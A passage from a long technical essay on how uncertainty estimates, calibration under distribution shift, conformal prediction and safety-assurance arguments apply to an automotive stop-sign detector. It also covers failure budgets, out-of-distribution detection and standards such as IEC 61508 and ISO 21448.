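If the two estimates worked as intended, a shift to unfamiliar data would raise the epistemic one and leave the aleatoric one about the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports nearly this result for a model trained on one group of patients and applied to another. For the three quantities it forecast, the epistemic estimates were 21 to 47 percent higher in the new group, and the aleatoric ones differed by at most 9 percent. In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), however, both estimates rose under shift, so some of the new ignorance was estimated as noise. A developer who counted estimated noise toward the failure budget would then also be counting part of the shift.

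The best-known early comparison of calibration under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which tested several methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, fitted to undistorted images, worked well for slight distortions and poorly for strong ones. In a test on advertising clicks, it gave worse probabilities under shift than no recalibration. Ensembles did best under shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

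In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on satellite and aerial photographs. On two sets of color photographs, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of encoders pretrained on such imagery rose from 0.023 without distortion to 0.44 under fairly heavy simulated cloud. For general-purpose encoders, it rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, and the models were still overconfident. Withholding low-confidence answers did not solve the problem, because the models made many of their errors with high confidence.

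Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the damage. The ensemble result seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, possibly because Lehmann and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and trained only what came after it. The members of such an ensemble work from the same features, so their predictions can differ less than those of the separately trained networks in the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. A third method, which replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

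*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found the same problem in 3D object detectors for driving. Recalibration helped, but the benefit nearly vanished under simulated sensor and weather problems. Calibrators that also accounted for the density of the data around an input did consistently better. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls calibration without shift a weak predictor of behavior under shift. An ECE measured on ordinary test photographs is therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated a car's detector will be in winter.

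### Confidence far from the data

One common type of network provably grows more confident far from its training data, where it should grow less confident. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) multiply an input by an ever larger number. Beyond some point the input stays in a single region, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows at a steady rate. Under a very mild condition on the network, its confidence in one class then approaches 100 percent for almost every starting input.

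With two classes, a score gap of d gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the gap grows by 0.5 with each step away from the data, confidence is 62 percent after one step, 99.3 percent after ten and 99.995 percent after twenty. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap, so confidence still reaches 99.3 percent, but after twenty steps instead of ten.

Ulmer and Cinà (*Know Your Limits*, 2020) extend the argument to ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, for several measures of uncertainty, including the mutual information used as an epistemic score. They let a single input value, such as a patient's test result, grow without limit. Under their conditions, the uncertainty settles at a fixed level as the input moves farther from the training data, and that level can be low. If all members of an ensemble end up certain of the same class, the mutual information is zero.

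These proofs have limited relevance to cameras, because pixel values have an upper limit and an image can't be moved infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They also show that the problem isn't universal, since networks built from bell-shaped functions centered on the training examples give every class nearly equal probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem in ReLU networks by adding a class that provably dominates the original ones as an input moves away from the data. But that guarantee holds only far from the training data, so it doesn't cover an LED stop sign at an ordinary junction, where most of the picture resembles images the network was trained on.

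### Why conformal prediction needs exchangeable data

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on how accurate the network is. Suppose the network estimates the distance to a stop sign, and its developer wants a margin of error that holds 95 percent of the time. The developer runs the network on 99 new images with known distances, sorts the errors by size and uses the 95th smallest as the margin.

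The guarantee assumes that the 99 images and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but photographs from July followed by one from January generally aren't.

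*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the effect of a shift with two groups of inputs, which here can be images taken in clear weather and in fog. Suppose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 meters in clear weather and between 0 and 10 meters in fog. If 10 percent of a large set of calibration images are foggy, the 95 percent margin is 5 meters, which covers every clear image and half of the foggy ones. On the coastal route, where 40 percent of images are foggy, the same margin covers only 80 percent of images. The guarantee was an average over all images, so it held before the shift even though the margin covered only half of the foggy ones.

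*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration images. Foggy images are four times as common on the coastal route, so each counts four times, and each clear image counts two thirds. The margin grows to 8.75 meters and covers 95 percent again. The developer has to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. The relationship between inputs and right answers must also stay the same, which rules out changes of meaning. Finally, the calibration images must include every kind of input that can occur, because if none of them are foggy, there are no foggy images to weight.

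Other extensions give up some precision. *JAWS* (2022) describes methods with fixed weights that tolerate unknown departures from exchangeability but generally lose a bounded amount of coverage. The developer can also set a limit on the largest shift to expect, but has to choose it before knowing the actual shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that used 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures for calibration and 49,000 distorted ones for testing. Ordinary conformal prediction failed at every strength of distortion, while methods with a shift limit kept higher coverage.

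Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 uncertainty quantification methods on seven engineering problems, such as predicting the strength of old concrete from tests on young concrete. All the methods aimed for intervals that contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Without shift, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6 percent coverage on every problem. When the new data had little or no overlap with the old conditions, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give an answer. Tuning didn't help, because improvements on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the severe shift.

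The remaining method, weighted conformal prediction, can return an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to making no prediction. Under severe shift it did so for 85 percent of inputs and came close to 95 percent coverage on the rest. Abstaining is reasonable when the system has a safe fallback, but on the concrete dataset the method covered only 67 percent of the few inputs for which it gave a finite interval.

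Changes in what the inputs mean are harder to notice. One of the seven problems is an air-quality sensor that engineers calibrated up to the end of November and left running through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6 percent of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range, but cold weather and aging had changed what a given reading meant. Lawal and colleagues explain that the weighted method still gives an answer in such cases because the inputs resemble earlier ones, even though its guarantee no longer applies.

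### A stop-sign target of 0.002

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) instead includes distribution shift in the failure budget. Its example is also a stop-sign detector, whose target application scope is the public roads of Germany. A dangerous failure is a missed sign without a warning, and the developer has to show with 99.99 percent confidence that its probability is below 0.002.

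The calculation starts from the law of total probability:

P(failure) = P(failure | in scope) · P(in scope) + P(failure | out of scope) · P(out of scope).

If the car never leaves the scope, only the failure probability within it matters, and tests can put an upper limit on that. For a test on 100,000 images of stop signs to establish with 99.99 percent confidence that the detector's true miss rate is below 0.002, the detector has to miss fewer than 149. The threshold is below 200, the average number of misses at a rate of 0.002, because a detector with that rate could miss fewer than 200 by chance.

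But cars cross borders, and signs get new designs. Nobody can test the infinite variety of inputs outside the scope in a representative way, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. Let t be the upper limit from the tests and o the probability of being out of scope. Then

P(failure) ≤ t(1 − o) + o.

With o = 0.0005, the tested limit t can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. This allows roughly 105 misses in the 100,000 images.

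Warnings while driving can win some of this back. Suppose about 200 test images lead to a miss, and an uncertainty estimate flags 85 of them. The observed share is 42.5 percent, but with so few cases, the lower limit at 99.99 percent confidence is only about 30 percent. Writing d for that limit, Kläs and colleagues get

P(failure) ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o,

and t may rise to 0.0015/0.6995, or about 0.0021. (Strictly, d should be multiplied by 1 − o, which makes no visible difference here.) A detector that missed 200 of the 100,000 images would still not pass, because the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.0026. Passing takes about 160 misses or fewer. The confidence also slips a little, since two limits that each hold with 99.99 percent confidence are only sure to hold together with 99.98 percent.

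A GPS check can reduce the other term, o. If half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car is abroad, and the check catches 99 percent of those, o falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025 and t may rise to 0.0025.

The labels of the test images can also be wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every faulty label hides a dangerous miss. If one label in 1,000 is faulty, they subtract 0.001 from the permitted rate.

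| Included in the calculation | Permitted tested limit | With label faults of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 (fewer than 149 misses) | 0.0010 (fewer than 64 misses) |
| Out-of-scope probability of 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, with warnings that catch 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with a GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The out-of-scope probability affects the result most. At o = 0.002 it uses up the whole target, so without a way to detect out-of-scope use, the argument fails even if the detector never misses a sign in Germany. Such a value is plausible. A driver who passes the same number of stop signs every day and spends one day a year in France meets 1 in 365 of them abroad, or 0.0027. The GPS check would catch most of these cases, but not a new sign design in Germany.

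Yet o is the least certain number in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues propose estimating it from fleet data and expert judgment, and say that statistics alone usually can't supply it. They also let o grow over time as signs and streets change, so a safety argument that is valid in the year a car is sold can later stop being valid even if the car hasn't changed.

The quantity o does not cover every shift either. Fog in Germany is inside the scope, so if the roads become foggier than in the test images, o stays the same while the true miss rate rises above the tested limit. Kläs and colleagues handle this with a separate claim that the test images represent the scope, which needs its own evidence.

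The formula has no term for aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. A network's uncertainty estimate enters the formula only as a warning, and the developer credits it with the share of failures it has demonstrably caught, regardless of which kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

### Uncertainty wrappers and SafeML

One of the two tools Kläs and colleagues mention for the runtime part of the argument is an uncertainty wrapper, a program around a finished network that estimates the chance of a wrong answer from the circumstances rather than from the network's own confidence. The wrapper follows an earlier classification by Kläs and Vollmer, which separates model fit, input quality and scope compliance.

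*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the two main parts of an uncertainty wrapper. The first is a decision tree that sorts situations by factors that affect input quality, such as rain and darkness for a camera. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains that each leaf, or end point, of the tree covers one area of the target application scope and has its own error estimate. The second part is a model that estimates the probability that the car is outside that scope, for example from its GPS position. The wrapper combines the error estimate with this probability at the confidence level the developer requests.

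Suppose the leaf for heavy rain at dusk contains 3,000 test images and the detector got all of them right. At 99.99 percent confidence, its error rate there could still be as high as 0.3 percent, so the wrapper uses that figure. If the scope model gives a 1 percent chance that the car is out of scope, and being out of scope again counts as a failure, the combined estimate is 1.3 percent.

Wrappers cope well with changes in frequency, because the estimate for rain at dusk holds however often it rains at dusk. They don't handle changes in what an input means, and they respond to new kinds of input only if one of the listed factors also changes. An LED sign seen at noon in good weather falls in the leaf for those conditions, so it gets the same estimate as a familiar sign. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the German institute where Kläs and colleagues work, lists traffic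 signs, pedestrians and laboratory data similar to blood-cell data among the applications.

SafeML instead monitors the stream of inputs. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes it as a set of measures of the distance between the training data and a buffer of recent data. The measures compare cumulative distributions, which give the share of the data at or below each value. One simple measure is the largest gap between the two curves. If 20 percent of the training images but 65 percent of the last 500 camera images are at or below a certain brightness, the gap is at least 0.45. The system accepts the network's output when the distance is below a threshold, and a human operator intervenes when it is well above. In experiments, accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), researchers have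 applied SafeML to tasks such as detecting network intrusions and inspecting wind turbine blades with drones, and the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 on uncertainty in machine learning cites SafeML.

Comparing whole batches suits gradual changes such as the onset of winter. It can barely detect a single unusual image, since one LED sign among 500 images can move a cumulative curve by at most 0.002. It also cannot detect a new traffic law, which leaves the images looking the same.

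### Why nobody can state a catch rate for unknown inputs

The remaining option is a detector that judges whether each image is unfamiliar. Many such detectors use the network's own uncertainty, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can't work reliably. In a network that separates cats from dogs, uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose between those two labels. The network may be confident about an airplane because some feature of the image strongly favors one label. A picture with both animals in it makes the network uncertain even when that kind of picture is familiar.

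Fourteen networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets.

Epistemic scores also have this problem. They shrink as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that an epistemic score became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

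Training a network with examples of unknown classes helps only if the unfamiliar inputs it later meets resemble those examples. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training examples of "anything else" were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice. Larger models do better, though even the largest tested could not separate all unfamiliar images from familiar ones by their features.

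*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in several general settings no method can learn the task, but also gives conditions under which it is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several negative results into positive ones by requiring only non-uniform learnability, meaning that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This is a modest gain for a safety argument, because a developer who doesn't know which case applies doesn't know how much data is enough.

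Kläs and colleagues give a simpler reason for leaving such detectors out of the calculation. The developer has a representative sample of inputs from inside the scope but not from outside it, so the developer can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm but not how often it catches an input from outside. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of Japanese stop signs and 20 percent of LED signs. Its overall catch rate could be anywhere between those two figures, depending on which signs the car meets, or lower still if the car meets something that nobody thought to test.

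The GPS check is different because Germany has a definite border, so engineers can collect positions on both sides and count how often the check is right. Kläs and colleagues therefore give the check credit in the formula. They still recommend detectors for unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defense, but consider it questionable to count on them for any part of the 0.002.

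## Classifications that add a third category

The LED stop sign from the previous section fits awkwardly into a classification with only two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about it counts as epistemic, but developers who have never heard of LED signs don't know to collect photographs of them. Some researchers have therefore added a third category to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the car industry has in effect added one to random and systematic failure.

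Others doubt, for different reasons, that two categories are enough. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), which gives a statisticians' view, argues that the sources of uncertainty don't always divide into aleatoric and epistemic. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed 186 studies of machines that combine computing with physical processes, such as drones and self-driving cars. They call the division useful, but find that engineers also use many overlapping terms, such as sensor, scenario and specification uncertainty. Some of these terms cover both categories. Environmental uncertainty, for example, is aleatoric when the weather varies and epistemic when the developers have modeled the weather badly.

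### What the developers left out

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee add a third category, ontological uncertainty, which exists when a model completely omits a relevant aspect of the system. Their example is two planets that orbit each other. Someone who has only recorded the planets' past positions can give a probability of finding a planet in a certain place, and this randomness is aleatory uncertainty. The probabilities are inexact because the records are finite, which is epistemic uncertainty. An undiscovered third planet would make the predictions wrong however many records there were, and the possibility of such a planet is ontological uncertainty.

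The models in Gansch and Adee's scheme are those of the organization that develops the car, including its fault trees and its engineers' beliefs, so the scheme can cover ignorance that a network's epistemic score misses. They admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness. For the stop-sign detector, a poorly known miss rate for snowy signs would be epistemic, and the LED sign would be ontological. The mistaken instruction about crossing guards' signs would probably be ontological too, because the developers' belief about the labels is wrong.

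Gansch and Adee put all three kinds into one calculation using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. In their example, a camera system classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. They assume that 60 percent of objects are cars, 30 percent pedestrians and 10 percent something unknown. For a pedestrian, the output is "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.9, "car" with 0.005 and "none" with 0.045. The remaining 0.05 goes to "car or pedestrian", a category the analysts add to represent their ignorance about which of the two the system would choose. The probability of recognizing a pedestrian is therefore between 0.90 and 0.95, and more testing would narrow the range.

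An unknown object gets the output "none" with a probability of 0.7. (The published probabilities for unknown objects add up to only 0.9, perhaps because of a misprint.) Over all objects, the probability of "none" is 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.11, and unknown objects account for 63 percent of it. Better recognition of cars and pedestrians can't reduce that part. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 percent of objects are unknown. If only 1 percent were, unknown objects would account for 14 percent of the "none" outputs.

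It is hard to see where the 10 percent could come from. Gansch and Adee define epistemic uncertainty as ignorance that one is aware of. A team that adds an "unknown" state to its diagram is aware of its ignorance, so by this definition the uncertainty has become at least partly epistemic. Only omissions that nobody has allowed for remain ontological, and no calculation can include those. The category is probably more useful as a reminder to look for omissions than as a quantity.

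Data from cars in use can give a rough estimate of the probability that the next object will be of a kind not seen before. A standard method, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the share of observations that are the only one of their kind. If a fleet photographs a million signs and 20 of them have a design that appears just once, the probability that the next sign has a new design is about 20 in a million. This assumes that conditions stay the same and that somebody notices each new design, which may not happen if the detector classifies LED signs as advertisements.

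Gansch and Adee also sort remedies under four headings, which they adapt from Laprie's work on faults:

- Prevention means keeping the system simple or restricting where the car may drive.
- Removal means finding gaps through safety analysis during development and through observation of cars in use.
- Tolerance means using sensors with different weaknesses, or networks that report their epistemic uncertainty.
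- Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty remains, for example before deciding whether to release the car.

They recommend prevention first. They expect tolerance to help little against ontological uncertainty, because developers can build in only what they know. For this kind of uncertainty, they prefer observing cars in use. For the LED sign, engineers could look for junctions where human drivers stopped and the detector found no sign. But some cars have to encounter the new sign before anybody can improve the detector.

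### Model fit, data quality and scope

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) explains the three-part classification by Kläs and Vollmer that underlies uncertainty wrappers. Model fit covers the errors a model makes even with good inputs from its intended scope. Data quality covers the additional errors from poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images. Scope compliance is the probability that the current input belongs to the intended scope.

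A developer can quantify each of these. The detector in the fog example is wrong on 2 percent of clear images and 32 percent of foggy ones. Suppose a car driving in fog also has a 1 percent chance of being out of scope, which counts as a failure. The probability of failure is then 1 − 0.68 × 0.99, or about 32.7 percent. Model fit contributes 2 percentage points, data quality 30 and scope compliance 0.7.

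None of the three corresponds to aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Kläs divides the errors under model fit into bias, variance and irreducible error, so model fit contains both kinds. Data quality can also contain both, since retraining on foggy photographs removed most but not all of the errors in fog. A developer who knows only that data quality contributes 30 points has a good reason to make the car slow down in fog, but can't tell whether to collect more photographs or add another sensor.

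Scopes are also limited in time. Kläs gives the example of all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. In 2017, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs. Test data always come from the past, so Kläs considers such drift unavoidable in the long run. On this account, a new LED sign is out of scope, and so are the construction workers' signs once the law about them changes. The car could enforce a time limit by checking the date, but from 1 January 2017 it would have to treat every sign as out of scope, even those that hadn't changed.

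This classification has no category for wrong labels, because developers measure model fit against the labels. Kläs and colleagues later allowed separately for wrong labels in their stop-sign target of 0.002.

### A probability for unfamiliar inputs

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, derive three sources of uncertainty from the rules of probability. Let D be the training data, x a new input, y its outcome and M a model. Then

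p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · Σ p(M | x, D) · p(y | x, M, D),

where the sum runs over the plausible models. The factor p(x | D) shows how typical the input is of the training inputs, and they call the uncertainty it represents "domain uncertainty". The factor p(M | x, D) represents epistemic uncertainty, and p(y | x, M, D) represents aleatoric uncertainty. They mention that other researchers use "systematic" as a name for the epistemic part and "random" for the aleatoric part, which may encourage the comparison with failures.

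Brando and colleagues show why domain uncertainty needs its own factor by fitting several networks to points along a curve. The input runs from 0 to 1, with few points between 0.2 and 0.4. The networks' predictions still agree there because the points on either side make the course of the curve clear, so agreement doesn't show that there were plenty of data. Brando and colleagues also use the dominant kind of uncertainty to diagnose problems. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, the inputs probably lack something relevant. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, the chosen family of models may be too restrictive, and if domain uncertainty dominates, conditions may have changed since training.

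Brando and colleagues also recommend calculating the whole product as a single measure. A car that slowed down when this product was low could slow down for the wrong images. Suppose that one type of image makes up 10 percent of the camera's input and is completely ambiguous, with a 50 percent probability of showing a stop sign, while another makes up 1 percent and shows a stop sign with 99 percent probability. The product for "sign" is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the ambiguous image and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the clear one. The ambiguous image scores about five times as high because it is more common, so the car might slow down only for the clear one. Keeping the factors separate avoids this problem.

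Brando and colleagues also treat measurement noise in the inputs as negligible, which is doubtful for a camera at night. Of the aleatoric cases in the two-by-two table, sensor noise looked most like random failure. A change in the law also affects neither the three factors nor the usual estimates of noise and ignorance.

### Doubts about the safety argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine how far engineers can trust the safety case. They call a component acceptably safe if it meets its requirements with a high enough probability over the inputs in its scope. Zhao and colleagues use the same sum over inputs for the probability of failure. Nobody knows the distribution of inputs exactly, and a simple estimate gives every test image equal weight, so the estimated failure rate can differ from the real one. Burton and Herd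 call this difference an assurance gap.

Suppose 10 percent of the images in use are foggy but only 1 percent of the test images are. The detector in the fog example is then wrong on 2.3 percent of the test images and 5 percent of the images in use. Adding test images in the same proportions only makes the 2.3 percent estimate more precise.

Burton and Herd describe such doubts using Dow's four-level scale. Level 1 is randomness in the world, and level 2 is the statistical confidence in an estimate, such as the margin of error around the 2.3 percent. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid, so the shortage of foggy test images belongs there. At level 4, engineers don't know the structure of the problem well enough to make reliable numerical statements because, for instance, they may not know what kinds of stop sign exist.

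They then examine the context, evidence and inferences behind each claim in the safety case. For the stop-sign detector, a reviewer might ask whether the description of German roads is complete (context), whether the test labels are right (evidence), and whether a low miss rate per image implies that the car notices most signs (inference). That inference was the weak point in Pai's example with twelve pictures of one sign. Burton and Herd's outline of a safety case includes a separate claim that the labels are accurate, so someone has to look for mistakes like the one about crossing guards' signs.

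One of their examples is a pedestrian detector whose developers can't fully define what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest requiring it to detect all obstacles instead. The equivalent for stop signs might be a car that stops at every junction on its map whether or not it detects a sign, which would be safer but very slow.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on judgment. Burton and Herd mention methods that combine the confidence in each claim into one figure, but point out that the inputs are themselves uncertain and subjective. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same shortage of foggy images creates mild or severe doubt.

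A plausible way to classify four of the detector's problems under each scheme is as follows.

| Problem | Gansch and Adee's scheme | Kläs and Vollmer's scheme | Brando and colleagues' scheme | Burton and Herd's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Aleatory | Data quality | Assumed to be negligible | Level 1 |
| Too few foggy images | Epistemic | Data quality | Domain | Level 3 |
| LED signs that nobody expected | Ontological | Scope compliance | Domain, if the image looks unusual | Level 4 |
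| Wrong labels for crossing guards' signs | Ontological | No place | No place | Level 3 |

The schemes differ most on the wrong labels, because only two of them include the developers' beliefs. None of them requires a new category of *failure*. Under IEC 61508, the misses caused by fog, new signs and wrong labels are all systematic failures if the hardware is working, whatever the uncertainty is called.

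### What the standards add

ISO 21448, a car-industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", comes close to adding a category of failure. As Burton and Herd explain, it covers hazards that can occur without a software bug or a hardware breakdown. Such a hazard arises when a system with a functional insufficiency, meaning a limitation in its specification or performance, meets a triggering condition. If a detector can't recognize stop signs with snow on them, that limitation is the insufficiency and the snow is the triggering condition. Developers try to discover as many triggering conditions as possible and make the system safe under them. They also have to set criteria for acceptable risk, such as a maximum accident rate.

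According to Burton and Herd, ISO 21448 is the basis for ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles that was still in development when they wrote. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, on its page *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, lists both among the documents that require a systematic approach to uncertainty. Requiring such an approach is much weaker than accepting a network's uncertainty estimate as evidence about a particular kind of failure.

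The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 makes AI a third technology beside hardware and software. Putzer and Wozniak, whose 2020 white paper *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* inspired the rule, explain that software engineers can trace each requirement to a unit of code, but a neural network's requirements are only implicit in its training data. AI therefore gets its own development phase, with a template process, or "blueprint", for each type of AI. The system's engineers give the AI developers requirements and a required performance level, and get back a component with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", which represents how trustworthy the component is, given the methods and measurements that went into it.

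The indicator thus resembles a safety integrity level more than a probability that a particular prediction is wrong. Putzer and Wozniak leave its exact definition to later work and don't introduce a separate class of uncertainty-related failures. The part of VDE's rule that covers individual technologies, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2022), refers developers to existing standards for hardware and software, so the familiar categories of failure still apply to both.

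Whether AI counts as software affects how its failures are classified, because IEC 61508 treats all software failures as systematic. In slides on measuring AI quality, *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme*, Adler (2022) found no good consensus on whether it does. The European Union's AI Act, as Adler described it at the time, defined an AI system as a kind of software, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 called it an "engineered system", which can be much more than software.

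The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, seems to stay closer to IEC 61508. Its table of contents lists sections on random hardware failures, fault models and statistical evaluation, as well as a 13-page annex on how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. No heading mentions uncertainty or a third category of failure. According to the catalog of the German standards institute DIN, the report is meant to make developers aware of risk factors, available methods and possible constraints.

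DIN SPEC 92005, by contrast, sets out requirements specifically for uncertainty estimates, with uncertainty wrappers as an example, and has been available for free since January 2024, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. Its classification of sources of uncertainty draws on Kläs and Vollmer's, and Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification. DIN lists sections on calibration, sources of uncertainty and an ontology of uncertainty. A developer could use the specification to produce a better estimate, but would still have to show what the estimate proves about failures.

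British guidance keeps more of the old vocabulary. The IET, a professional body for engineers, published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) as a supplement to standards such as IEC 61508. It has a section on avoiding "systematic errors due to data" and another on behavioral uncertainties. The IET acknowledges that the usual methods don't suit AI and that developers will need other safety arguments.

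### Whether a missed sign needs its own category

The case for a third category of failure starts from the lack of a complete specification. Gansch and Adee note that established standards deal with malfunctions, which are deviations from a well-defined specification, and that nobody can write a complete one for a complex self-driving car. Suppose the detector's only numerical requirement is to miss fewer than 1 sign in 500. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 meets this requirement, so on a narrow reading each miss is neither a random nor a systematic failure, even though the car drives into the junction. Calling the cause a functional insufficiency makes clear that somebody still has to deal with it.

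The opposing view is that systematic failure already covers such cases. The car as a whole has to stop at stop signs, so driving past one is a failure, and the definitions in IEC 61508 don't allow a third category. Specifications have had gaps before, as with the stability software that didn't account for trailers. A functional insufficiency with its triggering condition is very similar to a design fault with its trigger, and Schäbe described triggers that arrive at random without adding a third category. In this view, a snowy sign triggers a failure in the detector just as 29 February does in a badly written calendar program, and probability is only a forecast of when the car will encounter the trigger.

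That comparison is right about the cause of the failure, but the remedy differs. An engineer can find and fully correct the mistake in the calendar program. Retraining the detector on snowy signs will probably reduce the misses without eliminating them, and may make the detector worse at something else. The developer therefore has to release a product that still makes mistakes and show that they are rare enough. Following a list of recommended development techniques isn't enough to show this, so Burton and Herd address functional insufficiencies in a separate argument from systematic faults and random hardware faults.

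A measured failure rate can be treated as random failure without adding a third category. Braband and Schäbe include it in the existing budget for random failures, and Delseny and colleagues would extend the idea of random errors to learned models.

A separate category could also give developers an excuse to leave mistakes uncorrected. The wrong labels for crossing guards' signs come from a faulty instruction, which is a systematic fault that should be fixed. They also make the training data inadequate, so a developer could classify the problem as a functional insufficiency. If such signs make up 1 in 1,000 of the stop signs a car encounters, a detector that misses all of them still has only half the misses that a target of 0.002 allows. A developer who had to meet only the overall target could therefore leave the fault in place. Burton and Herd propose that developers analyze the causes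 of insufficiencies, which should make this less likely.

The opposite danger is to treat every failure as an ordinary systematic failure and assume, as Schäbe does, that careful development makes such failures negligible. That assumption is plausible for a well-tested brake controller, but not for a detector that misses several signs in every hundred.

The existing definitions favor keeping two categories, but a subdivision of systematic failure would be useful for components like the detector. It would contain failures whose causes developers can't fully list or remove, and whose rate they therefore have to measure. Developers would still have to correct known faults. Once somebody discovered the wrong labels for crossing guards' signs, the developer would have to correct them and retrain the detector, even if its overall miss rate was already below the target.
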